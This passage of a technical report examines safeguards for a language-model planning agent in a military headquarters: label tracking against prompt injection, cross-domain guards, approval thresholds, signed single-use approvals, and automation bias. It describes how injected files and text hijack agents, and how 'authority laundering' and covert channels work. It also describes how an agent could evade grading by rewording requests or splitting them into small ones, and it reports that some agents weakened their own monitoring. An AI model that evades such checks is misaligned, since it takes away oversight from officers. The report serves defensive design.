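| LLMbda | AgentDojo's banking tasks only, with three models | 2 in 1,296 attacked runs | 75% with GPT-5.2, against 67% for CaMeL with its checks off | Labels on sources are correct; every exit has a check |
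| APPA | 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench and 20 office workflows, with three models | 0 in 1,320 runs | 64–91% | Descriptions of the tools are accurate; no covert or timing channels |
| FlowSeal | Three privacy benchmarks, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0–3.3% of sensitive items | 72%, against 76% for the best defence that used only prompts | A model-based checker is right; no prompt injection or side channels |

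The protections seem to reduce agents' usefulness less than they used to. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the basic agent when it ran on GPT-4o, which often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024. In APPA's office workflows, which used models from this year, the protected agents completed 88–90% of tasks. Agents with the checks switched off completed 90–92.5%, but 30–39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded.

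In the FIDES tests, the program hid data only because the source was untrusted, never because the data was confidential. The zero in the attack results is therefore better evidence that FIDES resists hijacking than that it protects confidential data.

The LLMbda result is even weaker evidence about label tracking, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan would never use the tool that the attack needed. CaMeL with its checks off also allowed only 5 successful attacks in 622 completed runs. The theorem is much stronger evidence than the benchmark. In both successful attacks on LLMbda, a user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had declared the file trustworthy in advance, and labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one.

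FlowSeal's tests are the closest to R1 because they measured disclosure itself. In the worst test, 3.3% of runs leaked something. If the example system leaked at that rate while under constant attack, it would make six or seven disclosures a day. All four studies used simulated offices, banks or personal assistants (Shim and colleagues added a small trial on live email and document accounts), so a headquarters would have to measure its own rates for a SECRET network rather than adopt any of these.

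### When the agent can no longer send anything

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a label-tracking agent's label can only become stricter and that further reading cannot lift a block on sending. An agent that works through a whole watch in one context will accumulate restrictions until it cannot send allies anything.

When APPA blocks a message, it lists the steps that could clear the block. Someone with authority may approve that exact message, or a trusted program may remove the restricted parts. The agent can also avoid a block by reading restricted material in a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the agent's context and label. The branch returns one value in a form fixed beforehand, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list, and APPA then discards the branch's context. With one of the models, removing the lists of steps cut task completion on the office workflows from 88%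 to 35%, and removing the branches cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case.

The headquarters should require a release even for yes-or-no answers from a branch. FIDES lets a policy treat these answers as harmless because each carries at most one bit. Kravchenko and colleagues disagree, pointing out that putting an answer in a fixed form does not declassify it. They are right for R1, because a single bit can do serious harm.

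Before allowing a tool call, APPA also works out the label that the call would produce. One tool in the tests read a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single step. A check that looked only at the agent's current label would have approved the email, because the agent had not yet read anything confidential. A tool that compiled the day's reports and sent them would pose the same problem for the headquarters.

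FlowSeal instead uses a separate language model to check whether a proposed message reveals anything from the protected records. This checker receives the records and the message but does not receive the conversation, so a requester cannot argue with it directly. Shim and colleagues tested how much FlowSeal depends on the checker by replacing it. The agent completed none of the benign tasks when the replacement blocked every message, and the leak rate in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9% when it allowed every message. Almost all of FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends on the checker, which is the one part that reviewers cannot verify. The researchers report that it sometimes misses paraphrases.

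FlowSeal can also be too cautious. When the owner of the information was willing to consent, its agent made only 33% of the permitted disclosures, while agents with other defences made 61–86%. In the example system, a model-based checker should be able to block a draft but never to release one, so that its mistakes delay useful information without exposing a secret.

### The guard

Governments already use guards and similar devices, often called cross-domain solutions, to connect networks at different classification levels. The US Raise the Bar strategy covers all such products that protect classified government information, according to the National Security Agency's page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Slides hosted by CSIAC (2024) list the detailed requirements, then at version 4.1, and describe a government programme that tests the products. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn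 About Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor's page, says that guards must be impossible to bypass and that certification includes a laboratory assessment. A headquarters that buys a certified guard may be able to reuse that assessment as evidence for the "always invoked" claim, but only for the guard itself, not for the network around it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a wider view. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against thinking of cross-domain security as a single appliance that eliminates risk. The centre wants designers to start from the data that has to move, and to build a pipeline of functions that gradually establishes confidence in it, as Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains. For the coalition summaries, the pipeline could have four steps:

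1. Copy the draft's text into a new file with a fixed template, which discards the original layout and metadata.
2. Confirm that the label allows all four nations to read the text, or that an officer has released this exact text.
3. Search the text for caveats, codewords and facts that the classification guide lists as national-only.
4. Hold the summary until the next scheduled sending time.

Small programs can do the first, second and fourth steps, so reviewers can verify them. The third step is useful, but it may miss paraphrases, so it can support only a measured claim.

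Traffic into the national network is easier to control than traffic out of it. Slides by Nick Bachicha, of Sandia National Laboratories, mention data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. If coalition reports reach the national network through a diode, that connection cannot carry secrets back.

### What the officer releases

An officer must still release the warning about the road. APPA ties each approval to the exact message and gives the agent no further authority. The headquarters could do the same by storing a hash of the released text, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. The guard would recompute the hash and reject the message if the two didn't match.

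This does not help if a compromised national instance has hidden a covert channel in the text that the officer approves. It is better for the officer to release only a decision chosen from a list, such as "recommend the coast road". The coalition instance, which has seen no national-only reports, then writes the sentence, so the summary meets the delimited release condition. This also saves time if only some summaries need a released item. At three minutes each, handling 20 of the 200 daily summaries takes the officer about an hour, instead of ten hours for all of them.

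### Wrong labels, late summaries and combined facts

Nearly all of these protections depend on correct labels. A missing label is easier to handle than a wrong one. APPA treats a missing label as unknown, lets the agent keep working, and blocks the data at the exit if its status is still unknown. The headquarters could simply treat every unlabelled report as national-only.

A wrong label is more dangerous because it can defeat several layers at once. If someone marks a national-only report as releasable, the access check gives it to the coalition instance, the tracker lets its contents through, and the label passes the guard's check. Suppose each summary draws on ten reports and one report in 1,000 carries a label that is too permissive. About 1% of summaries, or two a day, would then use a mislabelled report. If every such summary disclosed something, the headquarters would have to keep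 these errors below about one report in 100,000 to meet its limit of 1 in 10,000. It therefore needs to measure the error rate by sampling reports. The guard's search for listed facts is especially important because it is the only automatic check in the pipeline that does not rely on the label.

The guarantees of FIDES, APPA and FlowSeal do not cover information leaked through timing. If both instances share hardware, heavy use of the national instance could delay the coalition summaries, and an ally who notices the delay might guess that an operation has begun. Sending summaries at fixed times hides delays shorter than the interval between them, and using separate hardware removes this cause of delay. Either measure would need its own claim, outside R1.

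Condition 3 needs a separate check, because checking labels does not detect forbidden combinations of facts. The guard could keep a 30-day record of each summary's contents and compare new drafts with it. If the template has separate fields for places and dates, a small program can make the comparison exactly. In free text, a person or a language model has to recognise the facts first, and the headquarters would have to measure how often that person or model misses one.

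## Which actions should need human approval, and how is the threshold enforced?

R2 requires a named officer's approval for any tasking request at or above the approval threshold. The headquarters still has to decide where the threshold lies and how software will recognise a request that reaches it. Armed forces already have thresholds for human decisions about force. These are a good starting point, but most rely on trained staff to judge how serious an action is.

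### Thresholds that armed forces already use

Engagement authority is the authority to order an attack on a target. A senior commander usually holds it and delegates part of it to subordinates who have to decide faster. For example, an air defence commander may let a missile battery fire at any aircraft that attacks it, but keep the decision to fire at an unidentified aircraft that is only passing. Delegation depends on circumstances as well as the weapon, so firing the same missile may require a general's approval before an attack begins but only a captain's afterwards.

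American forces use a five-level method called collateral damage estimation to assess strikes that could harm civilians. Analysts first check that the target is valid and look for civilian or protected buildings within the weapon's hazard area. If they find none, they can stop. Otherwise they go on to more detailed levels, where they consider smaller weapons, different fuzes and the strength of nearby buildings. At the fifth level they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. The rules for each operation specify which commander may approve a strike at each level, and more senior leaders must decide if the estimate exceeds a set number of casualties.

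This method is close to what R2 needs, because it uses an estimate of harm to determine who must approve an action. A tasking system could also follow the same order, clearing easy cases with a quick check and analyzing the rest carefully. But the method only covers strikes, so analysts would never see a request to move a surveillance drone away from a patrol, which involves no weapon but could get people killed.

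The simplest threshold concerns nuclear weapons, because it depends only on the type of action. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency, notes that a 2024 national security memorandum explicitly prohibited AI-controlled nuclear launches. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex.

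The change does not show that the United States now allows such launches. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting. Under the committee's text, an AI system could recommend every target as long as a human decided to launch. Thresholds based on action types generally have this weakness, because they cover the listed step but not the steps that lead to it.

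### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on human judgement is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

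The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that protect a base or ship from very fast or very large attacks.

These officials approve a type of weapon, and the directive does not require anyone to approve each shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe current practice, but a headquarters could not cite the directive as evidence for it.

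A tester could not derive a pass mark from "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that neither the 2023 directive nor its predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. Allies' wording is no more precise. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from Britain's JSP 936 and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. Vague wording lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a sniper's drone, but it means each project has to write its own threshold.

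The directive probably does not apply to the planning agent, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so when the agent asks a surveillance drone to leave a patrol, neither the agent nor the drone is covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this reading is out of date. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets, and software that fuses sensor data, chooses targets and directs drones could meet that definition without being a munition. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to the paper, this would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which would include the example system.

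For language models, decision support is a more pressing case than autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon, whereas Maven already uses such models to support targeting. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, cites press reports that Claude, used within Maven, helped US forces strike targets in Iran at a pace people alone could not have sustained.

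The directive may change soon. The June memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

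Democratic senator Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could put US troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI decision support, which is the gap that matters most for R2.

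Two proposals would make the American rule more specific. The Senate committee's bill would require ways for an operator to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, as well as records of the data and logic behind each target selection. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. A tester could easily check a five-second delay, and it would rule out approvals faster than anyone can read, though it would not show that the operator used the time to think.

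### Four ways to set a threshold

A headquarters that has to write its own threshold can base it on the type of action, an estimate of the consequences, whether anyone can undo the action, or a running total:

| Threshold | Example rule | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of action types | Any request to fire a weapon needs approval. | A small program can apply it exactly. | It ignores circumstances. |
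| Consequence score | Any request that scores at least 5 out of 10 needs approval. | It can take account of the patrol that relies on the drone. | The score is an estimate and may be wrong. |
| Reversibility | Any request that nobody can cancel before it does harm needs approval. | It saves officers' time for mistakes that they could not correct later. | Somebody has to notice a mistake in time to cancel it. |
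| Cumulative limit | Any request that takes the day's fuel transfers above 10% of the reserve needs approval. | It catches a serious action that arrives in small parts. | Somebody has to decide which requests belong together. |

A list of action types that need approval is the best foundation because nobody has to trust an estimate. The commander can list weapons, border crossings and electronic jamming, and a program can recognise these from a field in the request. However, a list of every action that might ever be serious would include all movement of drones and vehicles, and so most of the 60 daily requests. The list also works only if it is hard to disguise one type of action as another. If the tasking system has a general type called "other support", the agent may eventually use it for something that belongs on the list.

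An action that the headquarters can cancel may still do harm. The headquarters can recall a drone, for example, but it cannot undo an ambush that happened while the drone was away. Reversibility can therefore lower an action's score only if the headquarters could notice and cancel a bad request before it does harm. An officer has time to review a request after the agent submits it if a fuel convoy leaves in six hours, but not if an artillery mission starts in two minutes.

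### When the score is wrong

A score depends on judgement, whether it comes from an officer, a language model or a formula. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and 5 means the action could plausibly get somebody seriously hurt. The true score is the one that well-informed officers would agree on. The system has only an estimate of it, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ (their typical size), the chance of missing a serious action is:

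```
P(missed) = P(estimate < trigger) = Φ( (trigger − true score) / σ )
```

The trigger is the estimated score at which the system asks for approval, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With σ = 3 and a trigger of 5, an action with a true score of 8 is one standard deviation above the trigger. Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the system would let about 16% of such actions through without asking for approval.

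Actions at exactly 5 are harder to catch. With a trigger of 5, the system misses half of them however small σ is, because half the errors are downward. To miss fewer, the headquarters has to set the trigger below the threshold. The 1% point of the bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below its centre, so missing at most 1% of actions at exactly 5 requires a trigger of 5 − 2.33σ:

| Standard deviation (σ) | Actions truly at 8 that a trigger of 5 misses | Trigger that misses 1% of actions at exactly 5 | Trigger that misses 1 in 1,000 of them |
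|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | Almost none | 3.8 | 3.5 |

With σ = 3, the trigger has to fall by about 7 points. That puts it below the bottom of the scale, so every request would need approval regardless of its score.

Even with σ = 1, a lower trigger is safer but takes more of the officer's time. Suppose that 45 of the day's 60 requests have a true score of 1, ten have a score of 3, and five have a score of 6. A trigger of 2.7 would send about 13 requests to the officer, eight of them unnecessarily. The first draft of R2 allowed the system to grade only one serious request in 1,000 too low. If the headquarters applied that rate to actions with a true score of exactly 5, the trigger would be 1.9 and the officer would see about 22 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take a little over an hour, compared with three hours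 for all 60.

Reducing σ is therefore worth a lot of effort. The headquarters can estimate σ from the trial requests that two officers grade separately. If their errors are similar in size and unrelated, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores will be about 1.4 times each officer's σ. Averaging scores from several graders reduces σ. For nine independent graders who each have σ = 3, the average would have σ = 1. Nine copies of the same language model would do much worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

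The bell curve also leaves out the most dangerous errors. If the grader doesn't know that a patrol relies on the drone, it may score the request 1 every time when the true score is 8. Lowering the trigger to 2.7 would still miss this error. The fix is to give the grader the missing information, for example by recording in the tasking system which units depend on which drones.

An agent can also exploit random errors without meaning to. If it rewords and resubmits a refused request, the grader may produce a new estimate. When each attempt has a 16% chance of being graded below the approval threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one of four independent attempts will be. The tasking system should therefore grade the structured fields of a request, such as the unit, place and time, and ignore the agent's wording. It should also keep a serious grade for any later request with the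 same effect, unless an officer changes it.

### Small actions that add up

Even if each request were scored perfectly and the tasking system applied its rule correctly every time, minor requests could have a large combined effect. Suppose the agent may move up to 5% of the fuel reserve without approval. Ten requests for 4% each would move 40% of the reserve, and 25 such requests, fewer than half the number made in a day, would empty it.

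Small risks also accumulate. If each of the day's 60 requests had an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. An officer might well accept a 1% risk on a single request, but would be unlikely to accept a 45% risk every day without being asked to approve it.

Under a cumulative limit, the tasking system keeps a running total. A request that would take the total above the limit needs approval, and the officer sees the earlier requests along with it. The headquarters should set these limits in physical quantities, such as litres of fuel or hours without surveillance over an area. Adding consequence scores would make little sense, because two requests that each score 3 do not necessarily do as much harm as one that scores 6.

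The total should cover the previous 24 hours, not the calendar day. Otherwise the agent could use the whole allowance just before midnight and again just after. The system should also keep separate totals for each unit, area and resource, because a serious action can be split in different ways. The five small requests might involve five different units that all guard the same bridge, which a total for the area around the bridge would catch even if the totals for each unit did not.

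Some combinations of actions are dangerous in ways that can't be measured by adding up a quantity. Moving a drone and sending a patrol through the area it was watching may each be harmless alone, but doing them in that order may be dangerous. As with combinations of facts under R1, the headquarters can list the dangerous combinations it knows about and add to the list after exercises and incidents.

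### From a grade to a refusal

An approval threshold works only if the agent cannot send the request without approval. Tan notes that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator to make the decision. Such a policy may be enough for a trained crew, but an agent needs a technical barrier because it may misread its instructions or follow planted ones. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they were under.

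In the example system, the tasking system is the natural enforcement point because every request passes through it on the way to a unit. Like the reference monitor on the coalition connection, its check has to be outside the agent's control. It can handle each request in five steps:

1. Convert the request into a standard form with fixed fields, and reject it if a field is missing or unknown.
2. Grade it against the list of types, the consequence score and the running totals.
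3. If the grade is serious, look for an approval that matches this exact request.
4. Mark the approval as used and update the totals.
5. Send the request to the unit.

If any step fails, the tasking system refuses the request. A system that allowed requests by default would let everything through unchecked if the grading service crashed. Refusing can delay action, as with the patrol that has to wait while an officer is asleep. But R2 covers only requests that the agent submits, so officers can still give an urgent order by radio themselves. The headquarters should practise doing so, because staff who have no other way to act in an emergency will be tempted to switch the check off.

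Engineers can write the rules for the second step in a purpose-built language such as AgentSpec, where each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the headquarters might apply whenever the agent asks to move a drone, check whether a patrol depends on that drone, and hold the request for an officer if so. VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as code, then formally verifies the code against a specification before the agent runs. This can catch mistakes in the code, but it cannot show that the specification includes every serious action.

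Probabilistic behavioural contracts are more lenient. They specify how often an agent must comply with a rule and how it must recover after a violation. They would suit a requirement that the agent normally expland its requests, but not the enforced part of R2, because no recovery procedure can recall a fired artillery shell.

### What an approval covers

Each approval should cover only one action, so that the agent cannot resubmit an approved flight with a different road. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that addresses this problem for agents that edit software, send messages and run commands.

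CXI limits what the text that an agent reads can authorise. An agent can properly use a log of a failed test to identify which file to repair, but the log should not be able to mark the repair as approved or trigger a second attempt. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where text that should serve only as evidence ends up authorising an action. At the headquarters, an intercepted radio message might contain the words "approved by the chief of operations", and the agent might copy them into a request.

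To prevent this, CXI converts each proposed action into a standard description, called a manifest, and checks three things against it before anything happens:

- **The fields.** Each important field, such as the recipient or the target, must come from a source that has authority over that particular field. A report may supply the position of a damaged bridge, but only the approval service may fill in the approval field.
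- **The effect.** The authorisation covers what the receiving system will actually do, and not merely the text of the request.
- **The event.** A separate permission covers whether the action may happen now. It specifies the operation, its place in a sequence, how many times it may happen and when the permission expires.

A hash of the released text protects coalition summaries, but the check on an action's effect has to cover more than the text. Suppose an officer approves "escort the convoy along Route Blue", and somebody then redraws Route Blue on the shared map. The request still has the same words and hash, but it now sends the escort down a different road. The approval therefore has to include the route's coordinates or the version of the map that the officer saw.

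Circumstances can change as well. An officer might approve moving a drone at 0548, when no patrol depends on it, and a patrol might set out at 0555. An approval record for the example system could deal with this by listing the conditions on which the approval depends:

```
ACTION      Drone 7 leaves area K4 and holds over K9
WHEN        Starts 0600–0610, returns by 0640, one flight
GRADE       8 (approval needed from 2.7)
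MAP         Version 212
CONDITIONS  No patrol in K4 depends on drone 7
APPROVER    Maj. Hale; may approve surveillance moves in K
APPROVED    0548
EXPIRES     0610
```

The officer signs the whole record with a personal cryptographic key, which neither the agent nor its administrators can use. Before sending the request, the tasking system checks the signature, the officer's authority, the time, the map version and the conditions. If a patrol has set out since 0548, the approval lapses and the officer has to review the request again.

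The tasking system must also prevent the agent from using one approval twice. If two copies of the same request arrive together, both might go out before the approval is marked as used. CXI avoids this with a ledger that processes uses of a permission one at a time, so the second copy fails. The running totals need the same protection, because otherwise two simultaneous requests for 4% of the fuel each could both pass when only 5% of the allowance remained.

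Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 software-repair episodes and 720 AgentDojo episodes. In the software-repair episodes, 231 tasks ended in a safe completion and no unauthorised field, effect or event got past the check. This result is encouraging, but 400 episodes are too few to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, and none involved a military task. The better argument for an approval gate is its design, which reviewers can inspect. The 58% completion rate is a warning that a gate may prevent some useful work, although the rate reflects poor repairs and badly formed requests as well as refusals.

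CXI also depends on three things it does not check: the approvals are correct, the host computer and tools are trustworthy, and every action goes through the gate. It can confirm that a permitted source chose the target, but it cannot determine whether attacking the target is a good idea.

CXI's rule about influence would be hard to apply strictly at the headquarters. It treats an action as influenced by untrusted text if that text prompted the agent to propose it, even if every word of the request came from a trusted list. The planning agent does almost everything in response to incoming reports, some of which an enemy could have shaped. For serious requests, the officer's approval supplies the missing authority. For minor ones, the headquarters could issue a standing permission each morning, such as up to 20 fuel transfers within the rear area before 1800. This would also limit the total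 number of transfers, and the expiry time would keep the permission from remaining in force after the situation the officer wrote it for had passed.

### R2 in exact terms

The version below defines three phrases that the first draft of R2 left undefined: "at or above the threshold", "that request" and "graded too low". It sets the threshold at a score of 5 and the period at 24 hours, and the commander could change either.

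**R2.** A tasking request from the agent is serious if it meets at least one of these tests:

1. **Type.** The request asks for an action on the commander's list, such as firing a weapon, jamming a signal or crossing a border.
2. **Consequence.** Two officers with all the information that the headquarters held at the time would agree on a score of at least 5. The score takes account of whether the headquarters could cancel the action before it did harm.
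3. **Total.** Together with the agent's other requests from the previous 24 hours, the request would exceed a limit for a unit, an area or a resource, or complete a listed combination.

The assurance case then has to support two claims about serious requests:

- **Grading (measured).** The tasking system grades at most one serious request in 1,000 as below the threshold, with 95% confidence.
- **Approval (enforced).** The tasking system sends no request that it has graded as serious unless it holds a valid approval for that request. A valid approval carries the signature of a named officer with authority over the action. It fixes the unit, action, place, times, resources and conditions. It predates the sending of the request, has not expired, and works only once. If the tasking system cannot grade a request or check its approval, it refuses the request.

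Software can apply the first and third tests exactly if the fields in the request are accurate. Nearly all the uncertainty in the grading claim therefore comes from the second test, so the headquarters should concentrate its trials there. Officers should score a sample of the requests the system graded as minor, because nobody would otherwise look at them again.

R2 does not cover orders that officers issue directly, or harm that results because the agent failed to make a request. The five-minute limit on urgent approvals remains a separate constraint. R2 also does not specify how attentive the officer must be, so the assurance case needs separate evidence that officers can recognise a bad request and will reject it.

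## When is human approval an effective check?

R2's enforced claim would hold even if Major Hale, the officer in the sample approval record, signed 13 requests in a minute without reading them. The assurance case therefore needs a second claim, that the officer could judge each action and did so. A log can support the enforced claim, but it cannot show how carefully the officer read each request.

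Suppose the agent asks to move drone 7. The officer can judge the request only under these conditions:

- The officer has information that does not come from the agent's own summary, such as the patrol schedule.
- The officer has time to compare the request with that information.
- The officer knows enough about drones and patrols to recognise a bad move.
- The officer has the authority to refuse, and does not expect to be punished for the delay.
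- The officer has few enough other requests to give this one proper attention.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

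People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

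Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Many participants also had little judgement of their own for the AI to override. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

A later experiment gave the same task to future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. The raw results and the adjusted estimates were:

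| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of switching to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background and attitudes | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

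The researchers interpret the last row as distrust of algorithms, but this is doubtful because their count of rounds is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count probably includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although practice scores did not predict the errors in the statistical model. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none was yet a serving officer handling a queue of requests.

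Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but a headquarters that exaggerates its agent's test results could weaken its own approval check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, so a better agent may get less scrutiny.

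The experiment could not measure failures to act when the machine raised no alarm. At the headquarters, an officer might not notice that the agent never requested a drone for a patrol that needed one. Approval does not help here because the officer has no request to review.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically or after an operator's approval. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

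The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado crew didn't know that their identification system had a fault, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identification. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

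The crew had followed their rules of engagement, so a log would have recorded a valid human decision. But they had little independent information, little time and the wrong training.

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18, shows that an officer can authorise an action without meaning to. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, commanders kept the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18.

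These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate of 18% unacceptable. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Army had trained its operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. The war instead involved nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four, compared with nine real missiles.

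Hawley mainly blames the Army's rote training and unquestioning trust in the system, and had warned about both kinds of problem in a 1992 paper. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, accepts that human error played a part but argues that decisions about software development by procurement officials and contractors were central. A headquarters that accepts Hawley's explanation would train its officers on difficult cases. It could reasonably also involve them in designing the software, which is the remedy Ding's explanation suggests.

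The Army later taught crews how to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. American policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years. Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### When the machine is right

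Giving people more control does not always prevent these accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS air defence system. The two have similar automatic modes, but the Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending.

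This is the strongest evidence in these cases for using AI to reduce human error. A tired or frightened officer may misread a screen, and a second opinion from software could prevent a disaster if the officer takes it seriously. Horowitz and Kahn also found that AI advice helped people correct some mistakes. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes made on AI advice that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

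Some tasks also leave people too little time for an effective check. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators.

Decision support can also reduce the number of staff needed. According to the West Point study, an American corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. But a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

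### Options the officer never sees

An officer can review every request carefully and still make a poor decision, because the agent has already chosen what to present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

In their hypothetical example, an analyst picks a target from an AI-ranked list. The target then prepares to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The officers weigh that harm against the risk that the target escapes. They might never consider following the target to open ground, or checking again whether it belongs on the list.

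A request for approval is even narrower, because the officer can only accept or refuse it. The officer might confirm that no patrol depends on drone 7 and approve moving it without learning that an idle drone was closer.

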